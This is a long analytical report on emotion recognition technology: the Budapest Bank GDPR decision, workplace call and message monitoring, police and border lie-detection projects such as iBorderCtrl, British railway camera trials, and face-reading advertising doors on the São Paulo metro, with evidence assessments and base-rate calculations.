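The bank's privacy notice listed quality assurance and complaint prevention as purposes, but not customer retention, which was one of the bank's main aims. It contained nothing substantive about voice analysis. According to Lewis Silkin, the bank explained that telling callers about the analysis would have made the introduction to each call too long. Callers also could not object, because the system had no technical means of excluding anyone. The bank used the system despite knowing this from the planning stage.

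| Duty under the GDPR | Articles breached | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Have a lawful basis, including for new uses of the data | 5(1)(a), 6(1), 6(4) | The bank relied on its own interests without weighing them properly against other people's |
| Collect data for specified purposes | 5(1)(b) | It blurred customer retention, complaint handling and staff efficiency |
| Inform people clearly | 12(1), 13 | The notice left out the voice analysis |
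| Let people object, including to marketing | 21(1), 21(2) | Nobody could opt out |
| Take suitable measures and build protection into the system | 24(1), 25(1), 25(2) | The bank identified high risks but did little to reduce them |

Marketing appears in the table because the authority classified customer-retention calls as marketing. Lewis Silkin considers this reading of the law broad but probably correct.

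Accounts of the authority's decision differ on whether the bank had made automated decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. Lewis Silkin wrote that the authority had found automated decision-making, since the ranking influenced the employees who chose whom to call. But the authority's summary does not list a breach of Article 22. The authority did not pursue the question of automated decision-making because the software made no direct decision about anyone.

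### The balancing test

The bank had not asked for consent and relied instead on "legitimate interest", which lets an organisation process personal data if it has a genuine interest in doing so, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The bank's interests were keeping customers and running its operations efficiently. It failed the last part of the test. According to the DLA Piper blog Technology's Legal Edge, the bank established only that the processing was necessary for its aims, and did not consider proportionality or its customers' interests. The authority added that legitimate interest is not a last resort for organisations that have no other legal basis.

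The GDPR also requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing. The bank had written one and correctly classed the voice analysis as high-risk. But the assessment relied on informing customers and letting them object as safeguards, and the bank did neither in practice.

The software's poor accuracy also counted against the bank. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR* (2022) reports that the authority found the software ineffective at predicting customers' emotions, and an intrusion is hard to justify if it does not achieve its purpose. Better software would not have changed the outcome, because callers would still not have known about it and the authority thought that assessing people's emotions with AI was justified only in rare situations, such as the treatment of some patients.

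The authority wanted a separate balancing test for employees because their subordinate position makes them vulnerable. Technology's Legal Edge says the authority accepted only free and informed consent as a basis for analysing emotion in voices, while CMS says more cautiously that it "hinted" at this. An employee may worry that refusing will affect their next appraisal, whereas a customer who refuses can still expect the bank to answer the phone. European regulators generally doubt that consent at work is free, so a strict consent rule would leave employers very little room to analyse their staff's emotions.

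The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and gave it 60 days to make the rest of the processing lawful. The bank could continue searching calls for keywords, for example, if it met the GDPR's requirements. It also had to use only the employee data that was necessary and inform employees properly. A court later upheld the decision, according to Liber and Bereczki (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*.

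Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the authority reached this result without explicitly classing the voice data as biometric data under Article 9, which gives extra protection to special categories such as health data. Under the GDPR, biometric data must allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Software that measures how loudly someone speaks does not have to identify them, and the bank already knew who its customers were. Callers and staff could therefore have less protection, because a more careful bank might not have to meet the stricter conditions of Article 9 either. The EU's AI Act, which bans most emotion inference at work, defines biometric data without the identification requirement.

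### Coaching during the call

Budapest Bank analysed calls overnight, but other systems instruct the agent during the call. The American insurer MetLife has for years used software that analyses its agents' energy, pace and tone. An agent who sounds tired sees a coffee cup on the screen, according to Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade*.

Kevin Roose described the system in the New York Times in 2019, when 1,500 MetLife agents were using it. MetLife said the software, made by the Boston company Cogito, had raised customer satisfaction by 13%. The software also recorded each agent's results on a dashboard for supervisors and notified the supervisor if an agent minimised its window.

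Some of these prompts don't depend on a theory of emotion. Software can measure how fast an agent is talking, and many agents would want to know if they were rushing. But it can only infer that an agent is tired or lacks empathy. An agent may speak slowly and softly because the caller is elderly, or because they are discussing a death.

KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes Burger King's headset assistant, Patty, as a chatbot that tracks whether cashiers leave out "please" and "thank you" and also warns them when a soda fountain is running low. Tech Brew says that Patty rates workers' friendliness. It is fairly easy to verify whether a cashier said the two phrases, and the cashier can dispute the result by replaying the recording. But counting phrases is a poor measure of friendliness, because a sarcastic "thank you" would pass and a warm welcome in other words might not.

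### Products in use, products on sale and patents

Ellen Cushing tried or reported on several of the newer products for The Atlantic's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance*. She ran MorphCast, which analyses faces in video meetings, during a conversation with her boss. According to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*, it labelled her generally "amused", "determined" and "interested", and occasionally "impatient". Most people would accept such a description of themselves in a meeting, so it is weak evidence that the software works. MorphCast has moved its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area in response to the EU's ban.

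Patents get more attention than they deserve as evidence of what employers do. A Financial Times column from August 2026, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), lists filings by Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta, and notes that most patents never become products. Meta's application, filed in December 2025 and made public on 2 July 2026, describes a fitness wearable rather than a workplace tool. The device would record its owner's speech, laughter and sighs and adjust their exercise coaching to their mood. According to eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions* (2026), Meta says it may not develop the product even if it receives the patent.

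| Product or filing | What it analyses | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MetLife's call coaching | Agents' energy, pace and tone | In use for years |
| Aware | Sentiment and "toxicity" in Slack messages | On sale and in use |
| MorphCast | Faces in meetings, including on Zoom | On sale |
| Burger King's Patty | Drive-through workers' politeness | On trial, with a wider rollout announced |
| Framery's office chair | Heart rate, breathing and nervousness | Tests by the manufacturer |
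| Microsoft filing | Body language and expressions in meetings | Patent filing |
| Amazon and Nvidia filings | Emotion in voices or other audio | Patent filings |
| Meta filing | Speech, sounds and daily activities of a wearable's owner | Published patent application |

The office company WeWork developed a working prototype of a system to track moods in its buildings but never adopted it. An executive suggested using cameras to watch facial expressions and listening devices to analyse voices. An uncomfortable smile was enough to earn a high score.

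Nobody knows how many employers use such products. One industry forecast was that half of American employers would use emotion AI to monitor their workers' mental wellbeing by 2024, but forecasts from people who sell or promote a technology are not reliable evidence of how many employers use it. Few American states require employers to disclose electronic monitoring, so a survey of workers would miss those who don't know they are monitored.

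### Sentiment in staff messages

Written messages are the easiest material for employers to analyse, because they already store them and need no camera or microphone. The European Commission also interprets the EU's workplace ban as not covering them. CNBC reported in 2024 that Walmart, Delta and Starbucks were among the customers of Aware, which scores messages for sentiment and toxicity. Aware said its analytics tool could not identify individual employees, but it sold a separate investigation tool that could identify them in cases of extreme threats and other risks the customer had defined.

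*AI Will Rewrite Employee Experience, And Deep Listening Shows How*, from the consultancy Forrester, contends that current language models can separate tension from fear and burnout from ordinary stress, and that passive analysis produces "exponentially more insight" than staff surveys. Language models have become much better at interpreting text, but it is unclear whether they can tell burnout from stress. Burnout develops over months, and two people with very different workloads may both write "fine, I'll do it tonight". A fair test would need the employees' self-reports or a clinical assessment.

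Many employees ignore surveys, and others give safe answers because they doubt that their replies are anonymous. Passive analysis of their messages avoids these problems, but secret analysis depends on employees not changing what they write. Once they find out, they can move their complaints to a private chat, and the company's sentiment score may improve while morale gets worse. In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Benjamin Granger of the survey company Qualtrics argues that listening to employees becomes monitoring when it is done secretly.

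Some researchers are trying to help teams without grading their members. Nick Haber of Stanford University places AI agents in workplace Slack conversations to bring out neglected opinions and repair misunderstandings. In IBM's *The workplace learns to feel*, he says the agents follow the rhythm of the conversation and are not meant to police tone or emotions. An agent can notice that nobody replied to a colleague's suggestion without judging how the colleague feels.

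### What employers hope to gain

Employers have reasonable aims in monitoring calls. Handling angry callers all day is exhausting, and a manager who knows which agents have had the worst calls can offer them a break. Software can check every call, whereas a supervisor who listens to a few each month may happen to pick an agent's worst. Companies also argue that detailed tracking improves safety and lets them reward good work.

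The published evidence for these benefits is thin. MetLife's 13% is the company's own figure, and without a comparison group it doesn't show how much satisfaction would have risen anyway, for example because of new training. A large call centre could measure the effect quite easily by giving the software to half its agents at random and comparing complaints, repeat calls, sick leave and resignations over a year. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi conclude in *Emotion AI at Work* (2023) that science has not established the claimed benefits to organisations.

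A simpler tool might relieve stress just as well. The agent already knows that a caller was abusive and could press a button to ask for five minutes away from the phone. In safety, the most persuasive examples are systems that detect tiredness in drivers and pilots, but EU law treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. The success of these systems would be little evidence that software can detect anger or low morale.

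Faces are also hard to interpret at work. In *"I Didn't Know I Looked Angry"* (2022), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues had 15 employees of a technology company keep a diary of their feelings for a day while software analysed their faces. The software often disagreed with the diaries, and adding information about what people were working on raised the match to 58.6% at best. The study was small and short, but it compared the software with self-reports in a real workplace, which vendors rarely do.

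### Performing for the software

Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each between June and October 2021. Six knew that their employers used software to infer their feelings or other inner states, and most of the six dealt with the public. The other nine imagined that the monitoring they already experienced, such as security cameras, could also detect emotions. To avoid leading the workers, the interviewers used words such as "AI" or "surveillance" only if the worker did first, and they asked about privacy last.

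One customer service representative said that when the software classed her as not "perky enough", she received a whispered message telling her to smile more. In 1983 the sociologist Arlie Hochschild used the term "emotional labour" for producing or suppressing feelings because a job requires it. Service jobs required cheerfulness long before the software existed, but a supervisor cannot listen to every minute of every call. Workers who did not know what the software recorded, or who would see it, felt they had to sound positive all the time.

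Hochschild distinguished surface acting, in which a worker only displays the feeling, from deep acting, in which the worker tries to feel it. A 2011 meta-analysis of 95 studies by Ute Hülsheger and Anna Schewe linked surface acting to exhaustion and other signs of poor wellbeing. Deep acting was only weakly linked to these problems and was associated with happier customers. Software that scores the voice cannot distinguish the two, so it scores surface acting just as highly. An agent on the fortieth call of the day will probably choose surface acting because it takes less effort. A system sold to reduce burnout could therefore add to it, although nobody seems to have tested this directly.

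The workers also performed emotions to protect themselves. A worker who sounds cheerful can keep an employer from learning that they are unhappy, worried or grieving. Roemmich and colleagues see this as a way of preserving privacy that emotion recognition threatens, because the software is supposed to detect the feeling behind the performance. If it cannot, the performance still hides the feeling, but the worker has no way of knowing that.

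This study had just 15 participants, nine of whom were describing something they had only imagined. A larger survey by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) asked 395 American adults about emotion AI at work, with extra participants from groups the researchers thought most at risk, including people with mental illness. About a third (32%) saw no benefit to themselves, 51% worried about privacy, 36% feared that employers would accept wrong readings at face value, and 33% feared unfair decisions about their jobs. The survey measured opinions about risk rather than actual harm, but it shows that many workers would not experience the software as support, and a wellbeing programme depends on people trusting it.

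### How a wellbeing tool becomes a disciplinary one

Software bought to support staff usually has to produce the same data as software bought to discipline them. It must score individual messages, calls or faces before it can report that morale in a department is falling. If the company keeps those scores, a later manager can use them for something else without buying anything new. Budapest Bank used one set of results for two purposes from the start, to placate customers and to rate employees.

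Karen Boyd and Nazanin Andalibi (2023) studied 86 patent applications for emotion recognition at work, the analysis that Wong and colleagues drew on. The applications promised better wellbeing and safety, but also help with promotions, dismissals and assigning tasks. Patent applicants have an incentive to list every conceivable use, so the study shows what inventors consider acceptable, not what employers do. However, Andalibi writes in *Emotion tracking AI job workers fear being watched and misunderstood* (University of Michigan School of Information) that some employers use the technology as though it were flawless.

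Showing managers only averages, as vendors commonly say they do, protects people less than it seems to, particularly in small teams. Suppose a dashboard shows an average mood of 0.50 for a team of six, on a scale from 0 to 1. One member goes on leave, and the average for the other five is 0.56. If the others' scores have not changed, the absent person's score was 6 × 0.50 − 5 × 0.56, or 0.20. Hiding results for small groups helps, provided the software also prevents comparisons between two larger groups that differ by one person.

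Experts who advise employers suggest limiting how emotion data is used. In Allwork.Space's *Emotion-Reading AI Is Entering The Workplace, Raising New Questions About Employee Privacy* (2026), Korn Ferry consultants warn against using it to measure individual performance. Jeffrey Stanton of Syracuse University told the Financial Times that cameras tracking expressions could be useful if employers involved workers in the decision and did not use the results for "negative feedback". Such a promise is hard to keep when a company has to choose whom to lay off and already has a table of scores. It is also hard to define, since withholding a bonus from everyone with a low score is effectively negative feedback. Deleting individual scores immediately or showing them only to the worker would be a stronger protection.

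Workers with little bargaining power are the least able to enforce such promises. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told the Associated Press that these workers are often the testing ground for the most intrusive data collection. She also warned that employers can now build "dossiers" to punish workers or try to predict their behaviour (Bussewitz, 2026, *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*).

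### A right to emotional privacy

Roemmich and colleagues propose that the law recognise a right to emotional privacy. Their participants compared emotion data to medical records. One did not mind staff surveys, because she could choose what to answer, but objected to software that inferred her feelings from her writing or body. Another did not want her employer to know even that she was happy.

Roemmich and colleagues draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. By that standard, monitoring can violate employees' privacy even though people at work read each other's faces and voices all the time. A colleague who notices that someone has been crying may ask what is wrong. If the colleague writes it down with the date and sends it to the personnel department, most people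 would call that a betrayal, although the information is the same. Continuous recording and scoring is closer to sending that report than to asking what is wrong.

If software calls a calm worker angry, the worker's real feelings remain private, but the worker has to live with the label and may have to disclose those feelings to correct it. More accurate software would mislabel workers less often but reveal more of what they wanted to keep from their employer. Improving accuracy therefore cannot satisfy someone who objects to both the mislabeling and the loss of privacy. Roemmich and colleagues conclude that neither technical fixes nor policy can prevent many of the harms, and that it is often better to refuse the technology.

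The United States has already restricted one such technology, the lie detector. Employers were using lie detectors widely by the late 1970s, including devices that analysed stress in the voice. In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which bans most private employers from using them. Workers cannot sign this protection away in an employment contract, which avoids the problem of consent. But the Act covers only devices used to judge honesty, so it does not apply to a voice analyser that rates a worker's cheerfulness.

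## Emotion recognition by police, at borders and in railway stations

The American ban on lie detectors at work does not apply to government employers, and police and border agencies in several countries have continued to test machines meant to reveal what people feel or want to hide. The people affected have even less choice than employees. A passenger walking through a station usually doesn't know that software is analysing their face, and a wrong result at a border or in a police station could lead to a search or an arrest. Three cases have a substantial public record: police use in China, a research project on lie detection at the EU's borders, and camera trials in British railway stations.

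### What Chinese companies sell to the police

The most detailed account of the Chinese market is *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), written by Vidushi Marda and Shazeda Ahmed for ARTICLE 19, a British organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression. They searched academic databases, a company directory and news reports in Chinese, and examined 27 companies. Ten offered products for public security, marketed for spotting possible threats in a crowd, watching people already identified as one, and questioning suspects.

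The interrogation products combine several signals. Xinktech's Lingshi system tracks 68 points on the face, analyses posture, words and body signals, and assigns one of eight emotions. A platform from CM Cross shows the officer a "tension index" and results from "normal" to "additional inspection suggested". Other products estimate pulse or blood flow from tiny changes in light on the skin.

Police forces have helped to train emotion recognition software. Xinktech worked with officers to label more than 2,000 hours of video, and EmoKit reportedly obtained 20 terabytes of interrogation recordings from a police department in southern China. A start-up called Miaodong said its software's accuracy rose from 50% to 80% after police in Liupanshui shared old interrogations. It is unclear what counted as a correct answer. If the software was scored against officers' own labels, an interrogator using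 it could mistake colleagues' impressions of suspects for independent evidence.

ARTICLE 19 relied mostly on company websites, marketing and Chinese news coverage, so some claims about China are much better supported than others. The last row of the table comes from a BBC investigation.

| Claim | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Companies sell emotion recognition for interrogations | Product descriptions, pictures of the software, displays at a police trade fair | Strong |
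| Named police forces have tested or bought it | Company statements and news reports | Moderate |
| Alpha Hawkeye's system led police to 153 "criminals" at Yiwu railway station in a year | One local news story | Weak |
| Miaodong's software is 80% accurate | The company's own figure | Very weak |
| Police tested such software on Uyghur detainees | One anonymous engineer, with photographs | Serious but unconfirmed |

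Xinktech reportedly sold Lingshi to police and prosecutors in Beijing, Xinjiang and five provinces, and one of its managers trained investigators at a police academy in Jiangsu. EmoKit's chief executive said in late 2019 that police in Qujing would test its product, and the company hoped to use the results to qualify as a supplier to the Ministry of Public Security. Signed contracts would be better evidence, because a start-up has good reason to exaggerate its customer list.

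The figure from Yiwu is weak evidence of emotion recognition, because the story's headline was about people carrying two different identity cards, which officers could discover by checking documents. It also matters how many innocent passengers the system flagged in the same year. Alpha Hawkeye ran pilots at other stations and at airports, but it is unclear whether the systems used there analysed emotion or only recognised faces.

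Screening crowds this way assumes that people feel guilty before they commit a crime and cannot fully hide their guilt. A paper from the Hubei Police Academy proposed training software on videos of criminals from before and after their crimes. But an attacker who believes in a cause may feel no guilt, and a passenger may feel guilty about something that does not concern the police.

Much less public information is available for 2025 and 2026, and it is unclear how many of these pilots became routine. China's rules on facial recognition, in force since June 2025, define the technology by its use in identifying people, so they do not directly address software that only infers emotion.

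### An engineer's account from Xinjiang

In May 2021 a software engineer told the BBC's Panorama programme that he had installed emotion recognition cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, home to 12 million Uyghurs, most of them Muslim. According to *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs* (2021), RNZ's republication of the BBC's report, he said the camera stood three metres from the person and described chairs that lock a detainee's wrists and ankles in place. The software produced a pie chart with a red segment for a negative or anxious state of mind.

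The BBC withheld the names of the engineer and his employer. He showed the BBC five photographs of Uyghur detainees and said the police had tested the system on them. He also provided evidence of how the software learned to detect small changes in expressions and skin pores. The photographs cannot confirm what the software did or how the police used the results. The Chinese embassy in London did not answer questions about the software, but said that all ethnic groups in Xinjiang had their rights fully guaranteed. ARTICLE 19 had separately found reports of sales to police in Xinjiang, which makes the engineer's account more plausible without confirming it.

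If the account is accurate, the test could hardly have shown who was guilty. Suppose half the detainees are guilty, and 90% of the guilty and 85% of the innocent are anxious when strapped to a chair. A detainee with a red chart then has a 51% chance of being guilty, up from 50% before the test. Sophie Richardson of Human Rights Watch objected that the police were treating understandable nervousness as a sign of guilt.

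### An automated interview at the EU's borders

The EU gave €4.5 million to iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from September 2016 to August 2019. AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl* lists 13 partners, including the Hungarian police and the Latvian and Polish border guards. Under the project's design, a traveller would upload travel documents from home and answer questions from an animated border guard while a webcam recorded their face. At the border, a human guard would scan the traveller's code, check their identity and see a risk score. The lie detector was one of several tools that contributed to that score.

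Strictly speaking, the tool detected deception rather than emotion. But its developers assumed that stress, the mental effort of lying and "duping delight", the pleasure of fooling someone, would alter how a liar behaved. O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, described how it worked. For each second of video, the software summarised 38 features, such as the state of each eye and the angle of the head. A neural network turned these into a score d between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). The score for an answer was the average over its n usable seconds:

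D = (d(1) + d(2) + … + d(n)) / n

The software labelled an answer truthful if D was −0.05 or lower, deceptive if it was +0.05 or higher, and unknown in between. Three seconds that scored 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1 would average 0.1, so the software would label that answer deceptive.

O'Shea and colleagues tested the network on 32 volunteers, each of whom packed a suitcase and answered 13 questions from a still picture of a guard. Fifteen told the truth. The other 17 had false identities and a forbidden item in their suitcases, such as soap powder standing in for drugs.

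When the researchers trained and tested the network on different seconds of video from the same people, it was right about 97% of the time. This is weak evidence of how well it would work on travellers, because the network had already been trained on each person in their assigned role. In a more realistic test, the researchers set aside one liar and one truth-teller, trained the network on the other 30 people, and repeated this nine times with randomly chosen pairs. Accuracy fell to 73.66% for the liars and 75.55% for the truth-tellers.

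Even these averages are very uncertain. Accuracy for individual liars ranged from 10% to 100%. With only nine results, a rough 95% confidence interval for the liars' average runs from 47% to 100%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. For the truth-tellers it runs from 57% to 94%.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, point out that the 86,586 one-second samples came from just 32 people, so the network probably learned quirks of those individuals. They also report that gender was one of the 38 features. Seven of the ten women played liars, compared with ten of the 22 men, so the network could have improved its score by treating women as more likely to lie. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged that the imbalance might have influenced the results and that they had too little data.

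The volunteers also had little to lose, whereas a real smuggler risks prison and an honest traveller may fear missing a train or being refused entry.

### What the border trials showed

The project's final summary, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, describes extensive tests in Hungary, Latvia and Greece and "very interesting and promising results", but gives neither the number of participants nor an error rate. Patrick Breyer, the German politician who sued for the project's documents, reports on his page *iBorderCtrl* that the European Commission conceded, in answer to parliamentary questions, that the project had not evaluated what share of people the software classed as liars or how often it was wrong. The results from the 32 volunteers are therefore still much better evidence than the pilot, although they are weak.

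It is also unclear who took part in the trials. In her answer to a *Parliamentary question* (2020), the EU's home affairs commissioner, Ylva Johansson, wrote that only the project's own staff had taken part and that the project had not planned to pilot a working system. But in The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), a reporter described taking the test before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. She answered truthfully, and the software classed four of her 16 answers as lies. The Hungarian officer told her that the system recommended further checks, but he didn't carry them out. She saw her results only after formally requesting them under privacy law.

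One false alarm is not enough to estimate an error rate, and the project may have treated a journalist's visit as a demonstration rather than a trial. The result might also have had little effect on the final assessment. Khan, Crockett and colleagues write in *Deception in the Eyes of Deceiver* that less mature tools had little influence on the prototype's overall risk score.

*Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024) found that no border agency in the EU was using lie or emotion detectors. The EU's AI Act does not ban their use at borders. Research continued, and a related EU project, TRESSPASS, developed software to look for nervousness or insincerity in travellers' expressions, gestures and posture.

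### The lawsuit over iBorderCtrl's documents

Breyer had asked the European Research Executive Agency, which managed the funding, for documents including the project's ethical and legal assessments. In January 2019 the agency released some and withheld the rest, partly to protect the participants' commercial interests. He sued that March.

The EU's General Court partly agreed with Breyer in December 2021. As the law firm De Bandt explains in *Breyer Case*, the court found that the agency had not fully examined his request for documents about the project's authorisation and had released too little about how the project was carried out. But the court accepted that commercial interests could justify withholding information about the technology itself. Breyer appealed, arguing that the public interest in a publicly funded lie detector outweighed those interests. The Court of Justice dismissed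 the appeal on 7 September 2023.

On appeal, the Court of Justice rejected part of the General Court's reasoning, which had relied on the participants' legal duty to respect fundamental rights. It said that having such a duty does not prove that anyone has complied with it, but this did not change the outcome. Neither court decided whether the lie detector worked or whether border guards could lawfully use it.

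The agency eventually released many more documents, heavily redacted. According to AlgorithmWatch, it blacked out almost all of one ethics report, including the passages on false positives. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting an algorithm they hope to sell. But an outsider could judge an error rate without seeing the algorithm, and travellers have a stronger claim to know it than competitors have to see the code.

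### Cameras at British railway stations

Britain experimented with similar technology earlier. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik describe a 2011 trial in which the UK Border Agency used facial and thermal imaging to look for stress and deception at an immigration desk. The Department for Work and Pensions also spent £2.4 million testing voice analysis over three years and concluded that it was not useful.

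The railway trials became widely known in June 2024, when Wired reported on documents that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained under freedom of information law. Network Rail, the public body that runs Britain's rail infrastructure, had tested camera software at eight stations, including London Euston, London Waterloo and Manchester Piccadilly. Most of the uses were unrelated to emotion, such as detecting trespassers on the tracks, overcrowded platforms and possible bicycle thieves.

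One part of the trials did analyse faces. When passengers crossed a virtual line near the ticket barriers, a camera captured their images and the system sent them to Amazon's Rekognition software. The software estimated each passenger's age range and sex, and could label them happy, sad or angry. Two of the purposes listed in the documents, measuring passenger satisfaction and increasing advertising and retail revenue, have little to do with keeping passengers safe.

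The documents are strong evidence of what Network Rail set out to test, but weaker evidence of how much emotion analysis took place. It is unclear how many of the eight stations used it. Nobody asked the passengers how they felt, and station reports described the accuracy of the analysis as impossible to validate. Amazon warns customers in its instructions that Rekognition assesses only how a face looks, and that they should not use it to determine a person's internal emotional state.

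Network Rail did not answer Wired's detailed questions about emotion detection. It said that it took security extremely seriously, worked with the police and security services to keep its measures proportionate, and always complied with surveillance law. Gregory Butler, chief executive of Purple Transform, which worked on the trials, said that the emotion analysis was discontinued during the tests and that no images were stored while it was active.

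The documents dated from April 2023. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, had already warned organisations in October 2022 to assess the risks to the public before using this kind of analysis. Stephen Bonner, the deputy commissioner, said then that emotion AI might not work yet, "or indeed ever", and that its risks currently outweighed its opportunities. He was particularly concerned about discrimination. The regulator had not seen any such technology that satisfied data protection law.

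The warning did not ban the technology. As of December 2026 Britain has no law specifically on emotion recognition, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to its police or railways. General data protection law still requires operators to have a lawful basis, treat the people they record fairly and inform them clearly. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies, and asked whether the framework should also cover software that infers emotions or behaviour.

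### Ten dangerous people among 100,000

Even with a good camera, crowd screening can produce far more false alarms than correct ones, because so few people in a crowd intend harm. Suppose 100,000 travellers pass through a station and ten of them intend harm. A system that flags 80% of the dangerous travellers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag eight dangerous people and 9,999 harmless ones.

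| | Intend harm | Do not intend harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9,999 | 10,007 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 89,991 | 89,993 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Of the 10,007 people flagged, eight are dangerous, or about one in 1,250. This is the same Bayes' rule calculation as for anger, but with a much rarer condition. If each flagged person needs a ten-minute check, officers will spend almost 1,700 hours on checks and still miss two of the ten dangerous people.

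Even if the false positive rate fell to 1%, the system would flag about 1,000 innocent people, and fewer than one in a hundred of its alerts would be right. For half of its alerts to be right, it could wrongly flag only eight of the 99,990 innocent people, a rate of 0.008%. A buyer also could not easily check the 80% figure, because real attackers are too rare to test on and volunteers with soap powder are a poor substitute.

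Flags are more often correct when the behaviour being screened for is more common. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik applied iBorderCtrl's reported accuracy to a border where 5% of travellers lie. Among 1,000 travellers, the software would catch about 37 of the 50 liars and wrongly flag 232 honest people, so about 14% of those it flagged would be lying. A flag would be more likely right than wrong only if at least a quarter of all travellers were lying.

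Wrongful suspicion also builds up over time. If the system flags innocent people at random one time in ten, a commuter has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 trips. Someone whose face the software consistently misreads may set off an alert on nearly every trip, and officers may then treat the repeated alerts as confirmation of their suspicion.

### The security case

Supporters of screening can reply that a flag only leads to another check, and that officers must choose whom to search because they cannot search everyone. In the example, searching 10,007 people at random would find one of the ten dangerous travellers on average, while the system finds eight. That is a large improvement if the next check is quick, polite and accurate. Researchers at Sichuan Police College similarly argued that automated checks at the Tibetan border would feel less discriminatory because inspections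 would be faster and involve fewer people.

The best evidence for this case comes from human observers. From 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration trained airport officers to look for suspicious behaviour and expressions under a programme called SPOT. According to a 2011 study for the Department of Homeland Security, the programme was about nine times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk traveller, such as someone with false documents or prohibited items. That is close to the eightfold improvement in the example.

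The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2013 that the study had design flaws and unreliable data. It also cited reviews of more than 400 studies in which people detected deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. According to ARTICLE 19, officers told the New York Times that colleagues were stopping black and Hispanic passengers because of how they looked. Even if the ninefold figure is right, it mostly concerns finding false papers and contraband, which does not show that the officers could recognise a terrorist.

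Vendors offer much weaker evidence. Chen Wei works for Taigusys, a Chinese company whose products monitor prisoners. He told reporters that technology could have prevented an attack in Guangxi in June 2020, in which a security guard stabbed 41 people (Taipei Times, 2021). A system would have had to distinguish the guard from everyone else who was upset that day, and someone would have had to take the alert seriously.

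Screening makes more sense when a false alarm does the person little harm. Network Rail planned to test suicide-risk detection at Euston, but the camera failed. A member of staff does no harm by asking someone on a platform whether they are all right if they are. But a system might identify people at risk better by detecting that they have let several trains leave than by labelling their faces as sad.

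### When the reading is right

More accurate software would reduce wrongful suspicion, but it would also put more pressure on people to hide what they feel. Some early evidence comes from China, where several schools have used cameras to score pupils' attention. Some pupils told reporters that they stared straight ahead so that the system would rate them as concentrating, and Chinese academics worried about children developing "performative personalities". But at Hangzhou No. 11 school, pupils stopped taking the system seriously when they noticed that it marked attentive classmates as unfocused.

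These are anecdotes from a few schools, but the difference makes sense. People have a reason to put on a calm face if the software responds to faces, but not if it flags people at random. They may also do it because they wrongly believe that a system works, so a vendor's exaggerated claims can have some of the same effect.

The pressure is most serious when the authorities want to know people's opinions. The researchers at Sichuan Police College believed their system could find "Tibetan independence elements" by their expressions. In July 2022, a research institute in Hefei announced software that used facial expressions and body signals to measure how well Communist Party members were absorbing political education. The institute soon deleted the announcement, according to Voice of America and other outlets. There is no evidence that either system could do what its designers hoped, but one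 that did could bring suspicion on people who had never said or done anything disloyal.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has signed but not ratified, allows governments to restrict expression in some circumstances but not to interfere with the opinions people hold. Systems that read a suspect's pulse could also weaken the right to silence, because suspects can refuse to speak but cannot keep their pulse steady. ARTICLE 19 found companies hinting to the police that their products could help officers get around protections against self-incrimination.

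There is little direct evidence that emotion recognition in public places has changed how people behave, partly because passengers like those at Euston did not know about it. Research on other kinds of surveillance suggests that it could. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics had fallen after the 2013 revelations about American internet surveillance, although reading them was legal. Breyer expects systems that detect conspicuous behaviour to produce a society of passive people who try not to attract attention.

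Protesters would have particular reason to worry, because many people at a lawful demonstration are angry and have come to show it. A lower error rate would not protect them, since accurate software would let the police pick out the angriest for closer attention.

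## The São Paulo metro doors and advertising that reads faces

Network Rail's documents listed advertising revenue as one of several purposes for its station cameras, but on the São Paulo metro it was the main purpose. In 2018 ViaQuatro, the private company that runs Line 4 under a public concession, installed "digital interactive doors" at seven stations, including Luz, República and Paulista. These platform doors had a screen for advertisements and public messages, and a camera that analysed the faces of people looking at the screen.

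### What the doors recorded

ViaQuatro's sensor identified expressions of anger, joy and neutrality, according to a company email that state prosecutors quoted in court (Ministério Público do Estado de São Paulo, 2018). A company press release from May 2018 mentioned four emotions. The sensor also guessed passengers' sex from the shape of their faces and used their height to classify them as children, young people or adults. ViaQuatro's president, Harald Zwetkoff, promoted the doors as a marketing tool that could help tailor messages to particular audiences or even increase sales.

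The software came from the American company AdMobilize. Teofilo, Kurtz and colleagues (2019) explain in *Public Civil Action IDEC vs. ViaQuatro* that the software inferred an emotion from about 80 points on each face. ViaQuatro also received passenger counts and figures for how long passengers stayed and paid attention.

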